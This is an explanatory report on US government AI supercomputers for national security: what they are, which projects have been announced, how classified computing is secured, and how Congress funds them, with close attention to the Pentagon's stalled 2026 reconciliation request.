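# US government AI supercomputers for national security: how they are funded, secured and overseen

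## What a government AI supercomputer is, and which ones have been announced

A government AI supercomputer is a large cluster of AI chips, used to train or run AI models, that a US agency owns or that a company runs for it at a government site. The federal government has bought very large computers since the 1940s, mainly to design nuclear weapons, break codes and forecast the weather. Since 2025 it has begun to buy, or ask Congress for, machines built around the same chips that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic use for their commercial models. The Energy Department has announced several at its national laboratories. The Defense Department, which has used the secondary name Department of War since September 2025, has asked for $29.5 billion for a programme called the AI Arsenal. The intelligence agencies want $9 billion for chips and the buildings to hold them.

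These projects are at very different stages. El Capitan, in California, already does classified calculations. The public first learned of the AI Arsenal from a few sentences in a budget request.

### Inside the machine

A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a processor that does many simple multiplications at once. Engineers designed it to draw images in video games, but it also suits AI models, which consist almost entirely of such multiplications. In a cluster, ordinary processors (CPUs) prepare the data and send it to the GPUs, and a very fast network lets the GPUs work on one problem together. The network is a large part of the cost. During training, thousands of GPUs must exchange results many times a minute, and one slow link delays them all.

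The Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California, has a small example of a government AI supercomputer. Military Times reported in July 2026 that the school had received a system from NVIDIA, the dominant maker of AI chips, with 36 CPUs and 72 GPUs in a single cabinet, or rack. Navy officials said it runs on the school's existing power and water supply, which is plausible for one rack, although a rack of this kind draws well over 100 kilowatts. Solstice, a machine planned for Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, is to have 100,000 GPUs. Housed the same way, they would fill about 1,400 racks and draw about 180 megawatts, not counting cooling, which is roughly the average draw of 150,000 American homes. Air cannot remove that much heat from chips packed so tightly, so engineers pump liquid through plates that sit on the chips.

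Current and former officials describe a shortage of Grace Blackwell chips at US spy agencies in *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026, reprinted from The New York Times). Grace Blackwell is an NVIDIA "superchip" that joins CPUs and GPUs in one unit. Much of the problem is power and cooling, because the agencies had not set aside enough money in earlier years for buildings that could provide them. Part of the $9 billion would pay for such buildings, but the officials expected a significant delay even if the money came at once.

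People use these machines to train AI models and to run them. To train a model, a developer starts with a huge set of random numbers, has the model predict the next fragment of a text, and adjusts every number slightly to improve the prediction. After trillions of fragments, the numbers encode a great deal about language and the world. The trained model consists of a file of these numbers, called the model weights. When someone runs the model, which engineers call inference, the weights stay fixed and the computer uses them to answer the user's question.

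Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, takes tens of thousands of GPUs for weeks or months, while one modern rack can run a large model for many users. The Monterey system is therefore big enough to run strong models, adapt them and train modest ones, which is what the school says its students will do. It is far too small to train a model that rivals those of the leading companies.

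Weights also take up little storage relative to what they cost to train. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone with the file and enough GPUs can run the model without the developer's permission and without paying to train it again. This appeals to agencies because they can install a company's weights on their own sealed machines and query the model there, but it also means that a thief only has to copy the file.

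An agency that has a model's weights still needs chips that can run it. According to the officials in the Inquirer's report, the newest versions of ChatGPT required Grace Blackwell chips, so the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, could not use or even test them on their classified networks. Anthropic's Mythos model ran more efficiently on the new chips but could also run on the older generation, and the NSA kept using it.

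### How it differs from a simulation supercomputer

Traditional government supercomputers solve the equations of physics. To simulate a warhead or the atmosphere, scientists divide it into millions of small cells, and the computer calculates how pressure and temperature change in each cell from one instant to the next. Small rounding errors can accumulate over millions of steps, so the calculation needs numbers with 64 binary digits, or bits. AI models are much less sensitive to rounding errors. They work well with numbers of 16, 8 or even 4 bits, and a chip can do many more multiplications per second with these shorter numbers.

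Announcements now use the exaflop, a billion billion calculations per second, for two different measures of speed. El Capitan, the nuclear weapons machine at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reached 1.742 exaflops in the standard 64-bit test in November 2024, then the best result in the world. For Solstice and its smaller companion Equinox, both at Argonne, the Energy Department and its partners announced 2,200 exaflops of "AI performance", which can't be compared directly with El Capitan's result. The two Argonne machines are to have 110,000 GPUs between them, which makes 20 petaflops (thousandths of an exaflop) per GPU, and that is NVIDIA's figure for this generation of chip doing 4-bit arithmetic. In 64-bit arithmetic each chip manages about 40 trillion calculations per second, so the pair would have a theoretical peak of between four and five exaflops. El Capitan's is about 2.8,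 so the Argonne machines together would be less than twice as fast by that measure.

The two kinds of machine are also becoming more alike. El Capitan has GPUs and can run AI models. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for nuclear weapons, is buying two new computers for Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. NNSA (2026) expects their NVIDIA chips to handle both simulation and "agentic" AI, meaning software that carries out multi-step tasks by itself. The term "AI supercomputer" therefore refers partly to a machine's hardware and partly to what its buyer wants to do with it.

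### Classified information, and the rooms that hold it

The permitted uses of a government computer depend first on how secret its data is. Most government information is unclassified, though officials may still restrict its circulation. An executive order divides classified information into three levels by the harm that disclosure could do to national security: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. Secret and Top Secret are the levels that matter for large computers.

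Nuclear weapons information has its own classification rules. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, Restricted Data covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material, and the use of that material to produce energy. Congress, rather than the president, created this category. A new fact about warhead design is Restricted Data as soon as someone works it out, unless the government has released it, whereas a military plan becomes Secret only when an official classifies it. A computer used to simulate warheads will therefore routinely produce Restricted Data.

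A clearance is the government's finding, after a background investigation, that a person is fit to see information up to a certain level. The Energy Department has its own clearances, Q and L, for nuclear work. The holder must also have a need-to-know, meaning that the person in charge of the information accepts that the holder's job requires it. Intelligence agencies further restrict Sensitive Compartmented Information, which is material that could expose their sources and methods. People may read, discuss or compute with it only inside a Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility (SCIF), a room or building that an official has inspected and accredited.

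An agency approves a computer for one classification level and connects it to networks at that level. Secret and Top Secret systems have separate networks, and neither touches the public internet. Companies cannot quickly convert an ordinary commercial data center to classified work, as the officials in the Inquirer's report pointed out, because classified data centers are physically separate and have stricter security. Analysts could take some problems to their unclassified networks, where up-to-date chips are plentiful, but former intelligence officials warned that this could expose secrets, since a question can reveal nearly as much as its answer.

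The classification level also determines who can use a machine. Monterey's NVIDIA system is on the school's own network, for students and faculty. Los Alamos opened Venado for research in 2024 but moved it to a classified network in 2025. The move gave the lab's weapons scientists a machine with frontier models on it, but researchers outside the classified programme lost access.

### What the agencies want computing for

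Two parts of the Energy Department run large computers. The Office of Science runs them for open research in fields such as physics, chemistry and materials, and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) runs them for the nuclear stockpile. The United States has not carried out a nuclear explosive test since 1992, so the weapons laboratories use simulations, along with experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, to judge each year whether aging warheads will still work. AI may speed this up. A model trained on many past simulations can estimate the result of a new one in seconds, and scientists then run the full calculation only on the promising cases. NNSA Administrator Brandon Williams said the new Los Alamos machines would help cut the time needed for discovery "from months to minutes". NNSA's release gave no measurement to support this claim, which is best read as an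 aspiration.

Both halves of the department now belong to the Genesis Mission, a programme that President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025 to join laboratory computers, scientific data and AI models in one platform. The department also uses AI computing, though this gets less attention, to test whether AI models could contribute to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats or to cyberattacks on the power grid, according to the Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) page. Staff with clearances who can recognise a dangerous answer can run these tests on government machines.

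The Defense Department's uses are more varied. Its best-known AI system, the Maven Smart System built by Palantir, combines intelligence for commanders and helps military personnel choose targets. The Inquirer reports that large language models are now being added to systems like Maven, and that the Pentagon has not explained precisely how AI has helped to find targets in Iran or elsewhere. Other uses are more routine and perhaps more dependable. Captain Michael Owen of the Naval Postgraduate School told Military Times that he had in mind distributing supplies, detecting threats in network traffic, and running weather models much finer than the usual 50-kilometer grid.

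There is some dispute over whether the department has its priorities right. In Military Times' *Army debuts data operations center to serve as information hub* (2026), Wes Bryant, a former Air Force targeting specialist who worked at the Pentagon's center for civilian protection, said that most AI development had gone into finding enemy targets and hitting them faster, and very little into mapping civilians or updating the lists of places not to strike. Jon Lindsay of the Georgia Institute of Technology thought AI best suited to planning, intelligence and logistics administration. (The Army center in the article's title, incidentally, is an office that helps units share data. It is not a building full of GPUs, and the similar name is a trap for anyone counting data centers.)

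Intelligence agencies have more text, audio and imagery than their analysts can review. Officials in the Inquirer's report said AI is particularly valuable for finding overlooked intercepts. The NSA has also recently taken a leading role in the government's voluntary programme for testing companies' models. The agency's deputy director would not say which companies take part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

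### The announced projects

The table lists the main projects in order of announcement. Sizes and promised dates are those the agencies or their vendors gave at the time, except for the intelligence agencies' plan, which no agency has announced.

| Project | Agency and site | Vendor | Size as announced | Announced | Promised for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | NNSA, Lawrence Livermore, California | Cray (now part of HPE), later with AMD chips | More than 1.5 exaflops (64-bit) | August 2019 | Delivery in late 2022 |
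| Venado | NNSA, Los Alamos, New Mexico | HPE, NVIDIA | 10 exaflops of "AI performance" | May 2022 | 2023 |
| Doudna | Energy Department, Berkeley, California | Dell, NVIDIA | More than ten times the performance of its predecessor, Perlmutter | May 2025 | 2026 |
| Lux | Energy Department, Oak Ridge, Tennessee | AMD, HPE, Oracle | AMD MI355X chips, number not given | October 2025 | Early 2026 |
| Discovery | Energy Department, Oak Ridge | HPE, AMD | AMD MI430X chips, number not given | October 2025 | Delivery in 2028, users in 2029 |
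| Equinox | Energy Department, Argonne, Illinois | NVIDIA, Oracle | 10,000 GPUs | October 2025 | First half of 2026 |
| Solstice | Energy Department, Argonne | NVIDIA, Oracle | 100,000 GPUs | October 2025 | After Equinox |
| Mission and Vision | NNSA, Los Alamos | HPE, NVIDIA | None given in NNSA's release | October 2025; NNSA release July 2026 | Full deployment in 2027 and 2028 |
| AI Arsenal | Defense Department, "multiple sites" | None named | $29.5 billion request, no number of GPUs | April 2026 | No date |
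| Intelligence agencies' chip plan | CIA, NSA and others, sites secret | NVIDIA chips | $9 billion request, no number of GPUs | Press report, May 2026 | No date |
| Naval Postgraduate School system | Defense Department, Monterey, California | NVIDIA | 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs | Launched July 2026 | In place at launch |

Doudna, included for contrast, is a civilian machine for thousands of university and laboratory scientists. It uses the same family of NVIDIA chips, Vera Rubin, as Mission and Vision, and nothing in the hardware shows that Doudna is a science computer and the other two are weapons laboratory computers. Lux, Discovery, Solstice and Equinox are also science machines, at Office of Science laboratories, but the Department of Energy presents them as serving national security as well.

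The promised dates may slip. The first parts of El Capitan reached Livermore in the middle of 2023, and the laboratory dedicated the finished machine in January 2025. Venado was planned for 2023 and opened in April 2024. Such delays are ordinary for first-of-a-kind computers. Mission and Vision also depend on a new generation of chips, and in July 2026 NNSA was still expecting the first Vera Rubin server, a CPU model, to arrive that summer for testing. In its release, NNSA said it had "unveiled plans" for the two machines, but NVIDIA had already named both in October 2025.

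The Monterey system, by contrast, is small for its reputation. Military Times called it "the Pentagon's most powerful supercomputer", but in the statement it quoted, the Navy claimed only a substantial increase in capacity for the school's own network. The Defense Department has long run simulation supercomputers with thousands of processors, including some at the center in Vicksburg, Mississippi, that Owen mentioned. The Monterey system, a single rack of 72 GPUs, might outperform them in low-precision AI arithmetic, but the article doesn't establish even that. The school got the system through a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), under which a federal laboratory and a company share staff, equipment or results without an ordinary purchase.

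Few details of the AI Arsenal's hardware are public. The fullest account is a passage from the budget request that appears in DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*. In it, officials propose to build a "full portfolio" of hardened data centers at several sites, all accredited as SCIFs, while buying and installing a first fleet of GPUs and AI supercomputers. They say they want to stop paying for "scattered clusters" and run one organized system. A Pentagon official told DefenseScoop that the new infrastructure would support AI throughout the federal government. Since every building is to be a SCIF, the department evidently intends much of the infrastructure for intelligence work. The department named no site, vendor or completion date. At current prices, $29.5 billion could buy a cluster in the same class as the largest commercial ones, but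 the passage does not specify how much would go to chips and how much to construction and power.

The same budget requests $4.2 billion for "sovereign" AI infrastructure. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military’s own AI infrastructure* explains the term as computing that the government owns and controls outright, with no commercial cloud provider in between.

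The intelligence agencies' plan may not belong in the table under that test. The agencies run their classified models mainly on networks that Amazon Web Services operates for them, and the officials in the Inquirer's report spoke of Amazon and other providers building the new data centers. The $9 billion may therefore buy chips in company-run buildings. The whole account comes from unnamed officials. The White House declined to discuss it and attacked the leak, without saying whether any of it was wrong.

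Private data centers on government land resemble these projects but fall outside the definition. In 2026 the Army began to offer land on its bases to private data center developers, and by March it had agreements at Fort Bliss in Texas and Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. In November it invited proposals for nine bases, according to *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers* (Wilkins, 2026). The firms would lease the land, build the data centers and their own power plants, and operate them. Some of the computing may go to the military. The Energy Department has similar plans for its own land. A headline about an "AI data center on a military base" will usually refer to one of these commercial projects.

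### "Artificial intelligence" becomes "super intelligence"

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to write "super intelligence" and "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI", so later official records of these projects will use the new terms. The order applies to correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. It appears on the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) page, and Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* has the full text. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports Trump's explanation that "artificial" is the wrong word for something so powerful.

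The order replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" but keeps the existing statutory definition (section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code), which includes ordinary software for prediction and recommendation. Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical system far beyond human ability, and a reader who applies that meaning to a federal budget line will badly misread it. Agencies need not rewrite older regulations, contracts or grants. Statutes keep the old term until Congress changes them, and the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, to 28 November, to propose wording for the change. For some years, a search of the public record for a single project may therefore need both terms.

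In November 2026, the Defense Department renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office. The office is responsible for Maven, and its website moved from AI.mil to SI.mil. Cameron Stanley, who runs the office, said that existing programmes and solicitations would continue without interruption. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found that the new site lists two officials, Stanley and his deputy, while earlier versions had named others. Pentagon spokespersons would not tell her who now directs Maven.

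## How the money is requested, approved and spent

In April 2026 the Defense Department asked Congress for $46 billion for AI infrastructure, of which the AI Arsenal is the largest part. By early December Congress had provided none of it. The department had asked for the money through reconciliation, a budget procedure that lets the Senate pass certain spending by simple majority, and Senate Republicans never brought the first step of that procedure to a vote.

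Newspapers report requested sums alongside money that agencies have already spent, often using the same verb for both. A request goes through several stages before the money is paid out, and the amount can shrink at each one.

### The ordinary path

Fiscal year 2027 runs from 1 October 2026 to 30 September 2027. Agencies begin preparing their requests more than a year ahead, and the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) cuts and reshapes them before the president sends a single budget to Congress. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research office, President Trump sent an outline of the fiscal 2027 budget on 3 April 2026, and the Defense Department followed with its line items on 21 April. The department lists the hardware it wants to buy in a table called the P-1. The president's request has no legal force, and Congress changes it every year.

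Congress then works on two kinds of law. An authorization act sets policy and recommends how much each programme should get, but provides no money. For the military this is the annual National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which the House and Senate Armed Services Committees write. An appropriations act provides the money by giving an agency the legal power to commit the government to pay. The two Appropriations Committees write it and publish a report with tables of how much each budget line should receive. If the department later wants to move more than a modest sum between lines, it has to go back to the committees.

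The committees often disagree with the department and with each other. For fiscal 2027 the Army asked for about $70 million for Black Hawk helicopters, including one new aircraft. The House Armed Services Committee proposed $320 million and seven aircraft, its Senate counterpart kept to the request, and the House Appropriations Committee proposed $690 million. A programme with supporters in Congress can therefore get more than the department requested, and there is a public record of what each side proposed.

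Congress rarely finishes its appropriations acts before the fiscal year starts. When it is late, it passes a continuing resolution, which mostly keeps agencies funded at the previous year's rate and normally bars them from starting new programmes. Fiscal 2027 began this way, with funding to 11 December. The department could not have started the AI Arsenal under a continuing resolution unless Congress wrote in an exception, which budget officials call an anomaly.

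After the president signs an appropriation, OMB releases the money in instalments, by quarter or by project, and may attach conditions. This is called apportionment, and the Antideficiency Act forbids officials to spend more than the apportioned amount. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 limits the White House's power to use apportionment to withhold money that Congress has approved, though the Trump administration disputes that limit. Once OMB releases the money, the department's comptroller passes it to the office that will do the buying.

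That office signs a contract, which creates an obligation, or binding commitment to spend. Congress sets a deadline for obligating funds, normally one year for operating money, two for research, three for equipment and five for military construction. The government pays as the contractor delivers, and the Treasury has five years after the deadline to settle the bills. Large computers can take years to deliver. More than five years passed between the announcement of El Capitan's contract, worth about $600 million, and the machine's dedication.

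### What the Defense Department asked for

Press accounts divided the $46 billion into $29.5 billion for supercomputers and chips, $12.3 billion for data centers and $4.2 billion for related equipment. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) gives the same three sums but not all of the same labels. Its Section 7, on next-generation technology, lists the $46.0 billion as a single entry, "Sovereign AI Infrastructure", and a table at the back shows the split.

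| Sum | Kind of money | Who would spend it | Name of the budget line |
|---|---|---|---|
| $29.5 billion | Procurement | Office of the Secretary of Defense | Major Equipment, OSD |
| $12.3 billion | Operation and maintenance | Defense Information Systems Agency | Defense Information Systems Agency |
| $4.2 billion | Procurement | Defense Information Systems Agency | Sovereign Artificial Intelligence (AI) Infrastructure |

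Officials use the name "AI Arsenal" for the $29.5 billion in other budget papers, which DefenseScoop quoted, but the name does not appear in the overview. The label "supercomputers and chips" is too narrow, because the money is to pay for the SCIF buildings as well as the first GPUs.

The label "data centers" for the $12.3 billion is therefore doubtful. The operation and maintenance account ordinarily pays for civilian salaries, electricity, repairs, leases and cloud subscriptions. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the department's networks, might use the money to rent space in data centers, run data centers or buy cloud computing. The overview has no further breakdown and does not show which of these uses officials had in mind.

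Only the smallest of the three lines has AI in its name, which has already misled people. Defence Blog found the $4.2 billion in the P-1, noted that the line had received nothing in fiscal 2025 or 2026, and treated it as the whole programme. It also reported that the P-1 listed no agency to administer the money, though the overview's table assigns it to DISA. The $29.5 billion is in a general line for the Secretary's office, where a search for "artificial intelligence" would miss it. That line also includes $1 billion for a proposed National Security Investment Fund, which is probably why DefenseScoop described the AI Arsenal money as also setting up that fund.

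Congress ordinarily approves military buildings project by project, with a site and price for each, and pays for them from a separate construction account. The mandatory request includes $407 million for defense-wide military construction, but all of it is for homeland defense ($217 million for a long-range radar and $190 million for smaller projects) and none is for data centers. The department thus proposed to use equipment money to build what it calls hardened data center facilities at several sites. That may be defensible if the data centers arrive as modules on trucks, as some now do. It would also have let the department put up the buildings without the usual project-by-project approval, unless Congress had required it.

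Officials justify the $46 billion in four sentences of Section 7. They call the present scattered clusters "operationally inefficient and fiscally unsustainable" and propose a central core for training models, regional computing centers in the United States and abroad, and small containerised systems for use in the field. They also list "contractor owned contractor operated capabilities", so the "sovereign" programme does not meet Defence Blog's definition of the term, which would require it to be wholly government-owned. The overview is far more exact about other purchases, such as $273 million for five fireboats and $6.1 billion for 1,429 Patriot missiles.

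The $46 billion is about 13 percent of the department's $350 billion mandatory request, and the AI Arsenal alone is a little over 8 percent. Drones are a larger item, at $53.6 billion. But the AI lines make up $33.7 billion, or 86 percent, of the $39.4 billion in defense-wide procurement that the department wanted from reconciliation. Defence Blog noted that the discretionary column for the $4.2 billion line is blank, meaning that the department requested none of it through annual appropriations.

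Shares of the defense budget depend on which of two totals is used. The White House fact sheet *Rebuilding Our Military* (2026) gives a total of $1.5 trillion, made up of $1.15 trillion in discretionary money and $350 billion in mandatory money. The Defense Department's own total is $1.45 trillion. The larger figure includes defense work done elsewhere in the government, chiefly the Energy Department's nuclear weapons programmes.

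### How reconciliation departs from the path

Congress grants discretionary funding each year through appropriations acts. Other laws provide mandatory funding, most of which goes to standing programmes such as Social Security that pay out every year without a new vote. The $350 billion would count as mandatory because it would come from a reconciliation law, but it would be a one-off sum, and Congress does not have to pass such a law.

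Reconciliation starts with a budget resolution, which both chambers must adopt in the same form. The president does not sign it, as McGuireWoods Consulting's *House Begins the Process of Third Reconciliation Bill* (2026) explains. The resolution instructs particular committees to write legislation that raises or lowers the deficit by up to a stated amount. The budget committees combine this legislation into one bill, which the Senate can pass with a simple majority because limits on debate prevent a filibuster. Ordinary bills generally need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to overcome a filibuster. Unlike the resolution, the reconciliation bill needs the president's signature.

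For defense, the instructions go to the Armed Services Committees rather than the Appropriations Committees. A single law both approves the programme and provides the money, which are ordinarily separate stages. Apportionment, obligation and payment follow as usual.

The change of committee also leaves less documentation of how the money is to be spent. The 2025 reconciliation law gave the Defense Department roughly $150 billion for both broad purposes and specific weapons, without assigning it to the usual appropriations accounts. The law had no committee report or explanatory statement linking each provision to a budget line. Regular appropriations acts typically come with these documents, according to the Congressional Research Service. One provision granted $250 million for advancing the "artificial intelligence ecosystem" without defining the term. In an ordinary year, the committee's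 tables would show which office would get the money and for what.

The Pentagon sent Congress the details after the law passed. In February 2026, seven months after passage, Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Spend $151 Billion on Ships, Missiles, Fighter Jets* (2026) described a spending blueprint that the Pentagon had submitted to lawmakers and Bloomberg Government had obtained. The Pentagon had published an overview of its mandatory money the previous summer, and it published another in 2026, but an overview of a request or plan does not bind the department as the committees' tables do in practice.

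If Congress had passed the AI Arsenal the same way, the law might have contained only a sum and a short phrase, leaving the department to choose the sites, the vendors and the split between chips and construction. The Armed Services Committees could still write long, exact provisions under reconciliation and publish a table, but conditions would be harder to impose. Under a Senate rule named after Senator Robert Byrd, any senator can object to a provision that has no real effect on the budget, and it takes 60 votes to keep it in. A senator could raise that objection to a rule on who may use the new computers or what the military may do with the models.

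### The Pentagon's reasons and the appropriators' doubts

At the April budget briefing, the department's acting comptroller, Jules Hurst, said it wanted mandatory money for increases that it expected to make only once, and for more flexibility about when to sign contracts. The 2025 law gave it such flexibility by letting it obligate the money until September 2029, longer than the usual periods for equipment, research or daily operations. The Department of Defense's *Fiscal Year 2026 Mandatory Funding Overview* (2025) counted $113.3 billion of the total toward fiscal 2026, which left the remainder for later years.

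This flexibility is useful for AI computing because a data center can take years to build and connect to the grid, while NVIDIA releases a new generation of chips about once a year. An office with expiring money might buy chips before it has anywhere to run them, or rush into a contract for a building. The intelligence agencies had trouble with Grace Blackwell chips because the two purchases were poorly timed.

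The argument that the increase is a one-time expense is weaker. Todd Harrison, a defense budget analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, told Breaking Defense (2026) that he would use a reconciliation bill for catch-up items, such as expanding munitions factories, for which a single influx of money makes progress toward a longer goal. A data center building fits that description. GPUs fit it less well, since commercial companies replace theirs every few years and a government that wants to run frontier models will have to do something similar. The $12.3 billion in operating money hardly fits it at all if it is for electricity, staff and leases, which are yearly expenses. The department would need to fund them from its regular budget from 2028 onward, and its public documents contain no plan for that.

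Members of the Appropriations Committees objected on other grounds. Representative Ken Calvert, the California Republican who chairs the House subcommittee on defense spending, told Air Force officials in April that he would put their priority needs "either in the base budget or in the supplemental", an extra appropriation outside the annual bill. His committee's report on the fiscal 2027 bill called the strategy "risky and uncoordinated", according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. House appropriators argued that recurring purchases should go through annual appropriations, and that a separate bill has different deadlines, committees and requirements for passage.

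Appropriators were right about the risk of relying on reconciliation, though they have an interest in the matter because it takes the money out of their hands. The department put its entire AI infrastructure request into a reconciliation bill that never came, and it had no smaller sum in the regular budget to start work in the meantime.

### What Congress had enacted by December 2026

The House acted first, adopting a budget resolution on 22 July by 216 votes to 214, according to PwC's *House passes budget resolution for third reconciliation bill without tax committee instructions* (2026). The resolution allowed $95 billion in new spending, including $60 billion for the House Armed Services Committee to distribute. The American Action Forum, a center-right policy group, described the $60 billion as money for the war in the Middle East and for military pay. The $60 billion is about $290 billion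 less than the request, and the $46 billion for AI infrastructure would have used up three-quarters of it. Even if both chambers had acted quickly, the AI Arsenal would have had a weak case for money from a bill of that size during a war with Iran.

In August, Senate Republicans postponed their budget resolution until the fall, according to Roll Call's *Republicans punt budget for reconciliation package into the fall* (2026). On 3 November, Democrats won majorities in both chambers. Nine days later, President Trump urged Senate Republicans to pass the $350 billion at once, before the new Congress arrived, although Mesa (2026) notes in *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"* that the main obstacles had come from his own party. By 18 November, Senate Majority Leader John Thune was calling it an open question whether he had the votes, according to CBS News'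 *Thune says it's still an "open question"*. The next day, Santaliz (2026) reported in *Republicans lost hope in Reconciliation 3.0* that many Republicans did not want to spend their last weeks in control adding to the national debt. Mike Rogers, who chairs the House Armed Services Committee and would have written much of the bill, said it was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026).

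On 5 December the budget director, Russell Vought, said that the administration would not consider reconciliation the following year and would seek its $1.5 trillion through "different vehicles". Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path To Get $1.5 Trillion* quotes him as saying that reconciliation was for the two-year period when Republicans could pass bills with only their own votes.

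Congress may still provide some of the $350 billion through the regular budget. In November the Senate Appropriations Committee released a defense bill of nearly $1.1 trillion that moves almost $69 billion of the mandatory request into the regular budget. MeriTalk's account of the bill covers missile defense, drones, munitions and satellites, but mentions the $46 billion for AI infrastructure only as part of the administration's request. The bill has $47.2 billion to speed up munitions purchases, nearly the same as the $47.0 billion for munitions in the mandatory request. If most of that money was transferred from the request, only about $22 billion of the $69 billion remains for everything else, which leaves little room for AI infrastructure.

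None of these bills was law in early December. The stopgap was due to expire on 11 December, and the two chambers had not agreed on totals for defense and non-defense spending, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request 'Cannot Be Cut'*. On 3 December Thune took the first procedural step toward a large bill that would contain another continuing resolution and perhaps the NDAA. *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (Richman, 2026) puts the NDAA's total at $1.14 trillion across the Defense Department, the Energy Department and related agencies. That is close to the discretionary request, which suggests that the NDAA does not include the $350 billion. Even if it did, an authorization would not provide the money.

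Senators were also bargaining over extra defense money to go with the stopgap, in exchange for limits on offensive operations against Iran. The money would replenish munitions and other military supplies, but the amount was still undecided, according to Jewish Insider's *Congressional Republicans receptive to a deal with Dems to limit scope* (2026). The White House wanted its own exceptions in the stopgap, which Defense Daily's summary lists as munitions, Golden Dome (the planned missile shield) and a new battleship. The summary does not mention AI computing, which suggests it was a lower priority.

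Congress passed two reconciliation laws in this period, the 2025 law and a second one in 2026 that funded immigration enforcement, but neither included the AI Arsenal. As of early December 2026 it had no appropriation, so OMB had no money to release and the department had none to obligate.

The House's budget resolution expires when the new Congress takes office on 3 January 2027. Democrats could adopt their own resolution in January and write a reconciliation bill, but President Trump would have to sign it, and they have shown no wish to use one for this purpose. Senator Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defense spending subcommittee, said there had never been a path for defense reconciliation, according to Defense Daily's *No Path To Defense Reconciliation, Including GOP’s $350 Billion, Coons Says*. Representative Adam Smith, who is to chair the House Armed Services Committee,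 said after the election that he wants a defense budget of no more than $1 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump’s $1.5 trillion defense budget to be blocked by democrats*.

Democrats' stated objections are to the size of the defense budget, the war and cuts to domestic programmes, not to government AI computing. If the department still wants the AI Arsenal, it can request a smaller version in the regular fiscal 2028 budget, where it would compete with ships and missiles for money and need Democratic votes. Appropriators would then write the funding tables, and they would probably ask how many GPUs the money would buy.

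### The intelligence agencies' chips and the classified budget

The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the White House had approved a $9 billion request for chips for the intelligence agencies, but that Congress still had to approve it. The newspaper also reported that the administration was already "reprogramming" $800 million to get computing capacity sooner.

Reprogramming means spending money on a different purpose from the one Congress appropriated it for, within the same account. It requires no new law, though agencies must normally notify the committees that oversee them and, for larger changes, get their agreement. The $800 million is therefore more certain than the other sum, though less than a tenth of its size. Another intelligence programme lost that money, and the officials quoted in the report did not identify which one.

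It is less clear what happened to the $9 billion for chips. The House's July resolution set aside $13 billion for the Intelligence Committee, according to Fortune (2026). (PwC's summary gives $10 billion, apparently because it swapped two committees' figures.) The $13 billion might have included the chip money or been for the Iran war alone. Fortune does not mention chips, and it describes the House plan as roughly matching a White House request made in June as the war continued. The resolution did not advance, so the $9 billion would have to come through an ordinary or supplemental appropriation.

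The public may not be able to tell if it does. The government publishes intelligence spending as two totals, one for the National Intelligence Program, which covers the CIA and most of the NSA's work, and one for the Military Intelligence Program, which supports commanders in the field. For fiscal 2024 Congress appropriated $76.5 billion for the first and $29.8 billion for the second. The law requires the Director of National Intelligence to disclose the first total within 30 days of the end of the fiscal year, but it does not require a breakdown by agency or purpose. An extra $9 billion would raise the 2024 National Intelligence Program total by about 12 percent, which is large enough to notice, but the public could not tell whether the money was for chips, satellites or a war.

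Most of this money passes through the annual defense appropriations act. Some lines in the public tables give only a name, such as "Classified Programs," and a sum. The explanation is in a classified annex that the committees write and that cleared members and staff can read. The intelligence committees authorize the spending in much the same way. The spending is therefore hidden more from the public than from Congress, although few members have the time or the cleared staff to examine a large computing purchase in detail.

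The Defense Department's request lists classified items alongside public ones. A $2.4 billion entry for "AI-Enabled Deterrence" appears directly below the $46 billion in Section 7, with a note that details are available at a higher classification. Some of that $2.4 billion could be for computers, but the public has no way to find out.

### How Congress pays for Energy Department computing

The Energy Department's supercomputers have a less eventful history and are better documented in public. Congress funds them each year through the Energy and Water Development appropriations act, whose subcommittee is separate from the one that handles the Pentagon. The two main programmes are Advanced Scientific Computing Research and Advanced Simulation and Computing. The first, in the Office of Science, pays for the open-science machines at Argonne, Oak Ridge and Berkeley, and received a little over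 $1 billion in fiscal 2024. The second, in the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), pays for the weapons laboratories' machines and gets around $800 million a year from a Weapons Activities account of about $19 billion.

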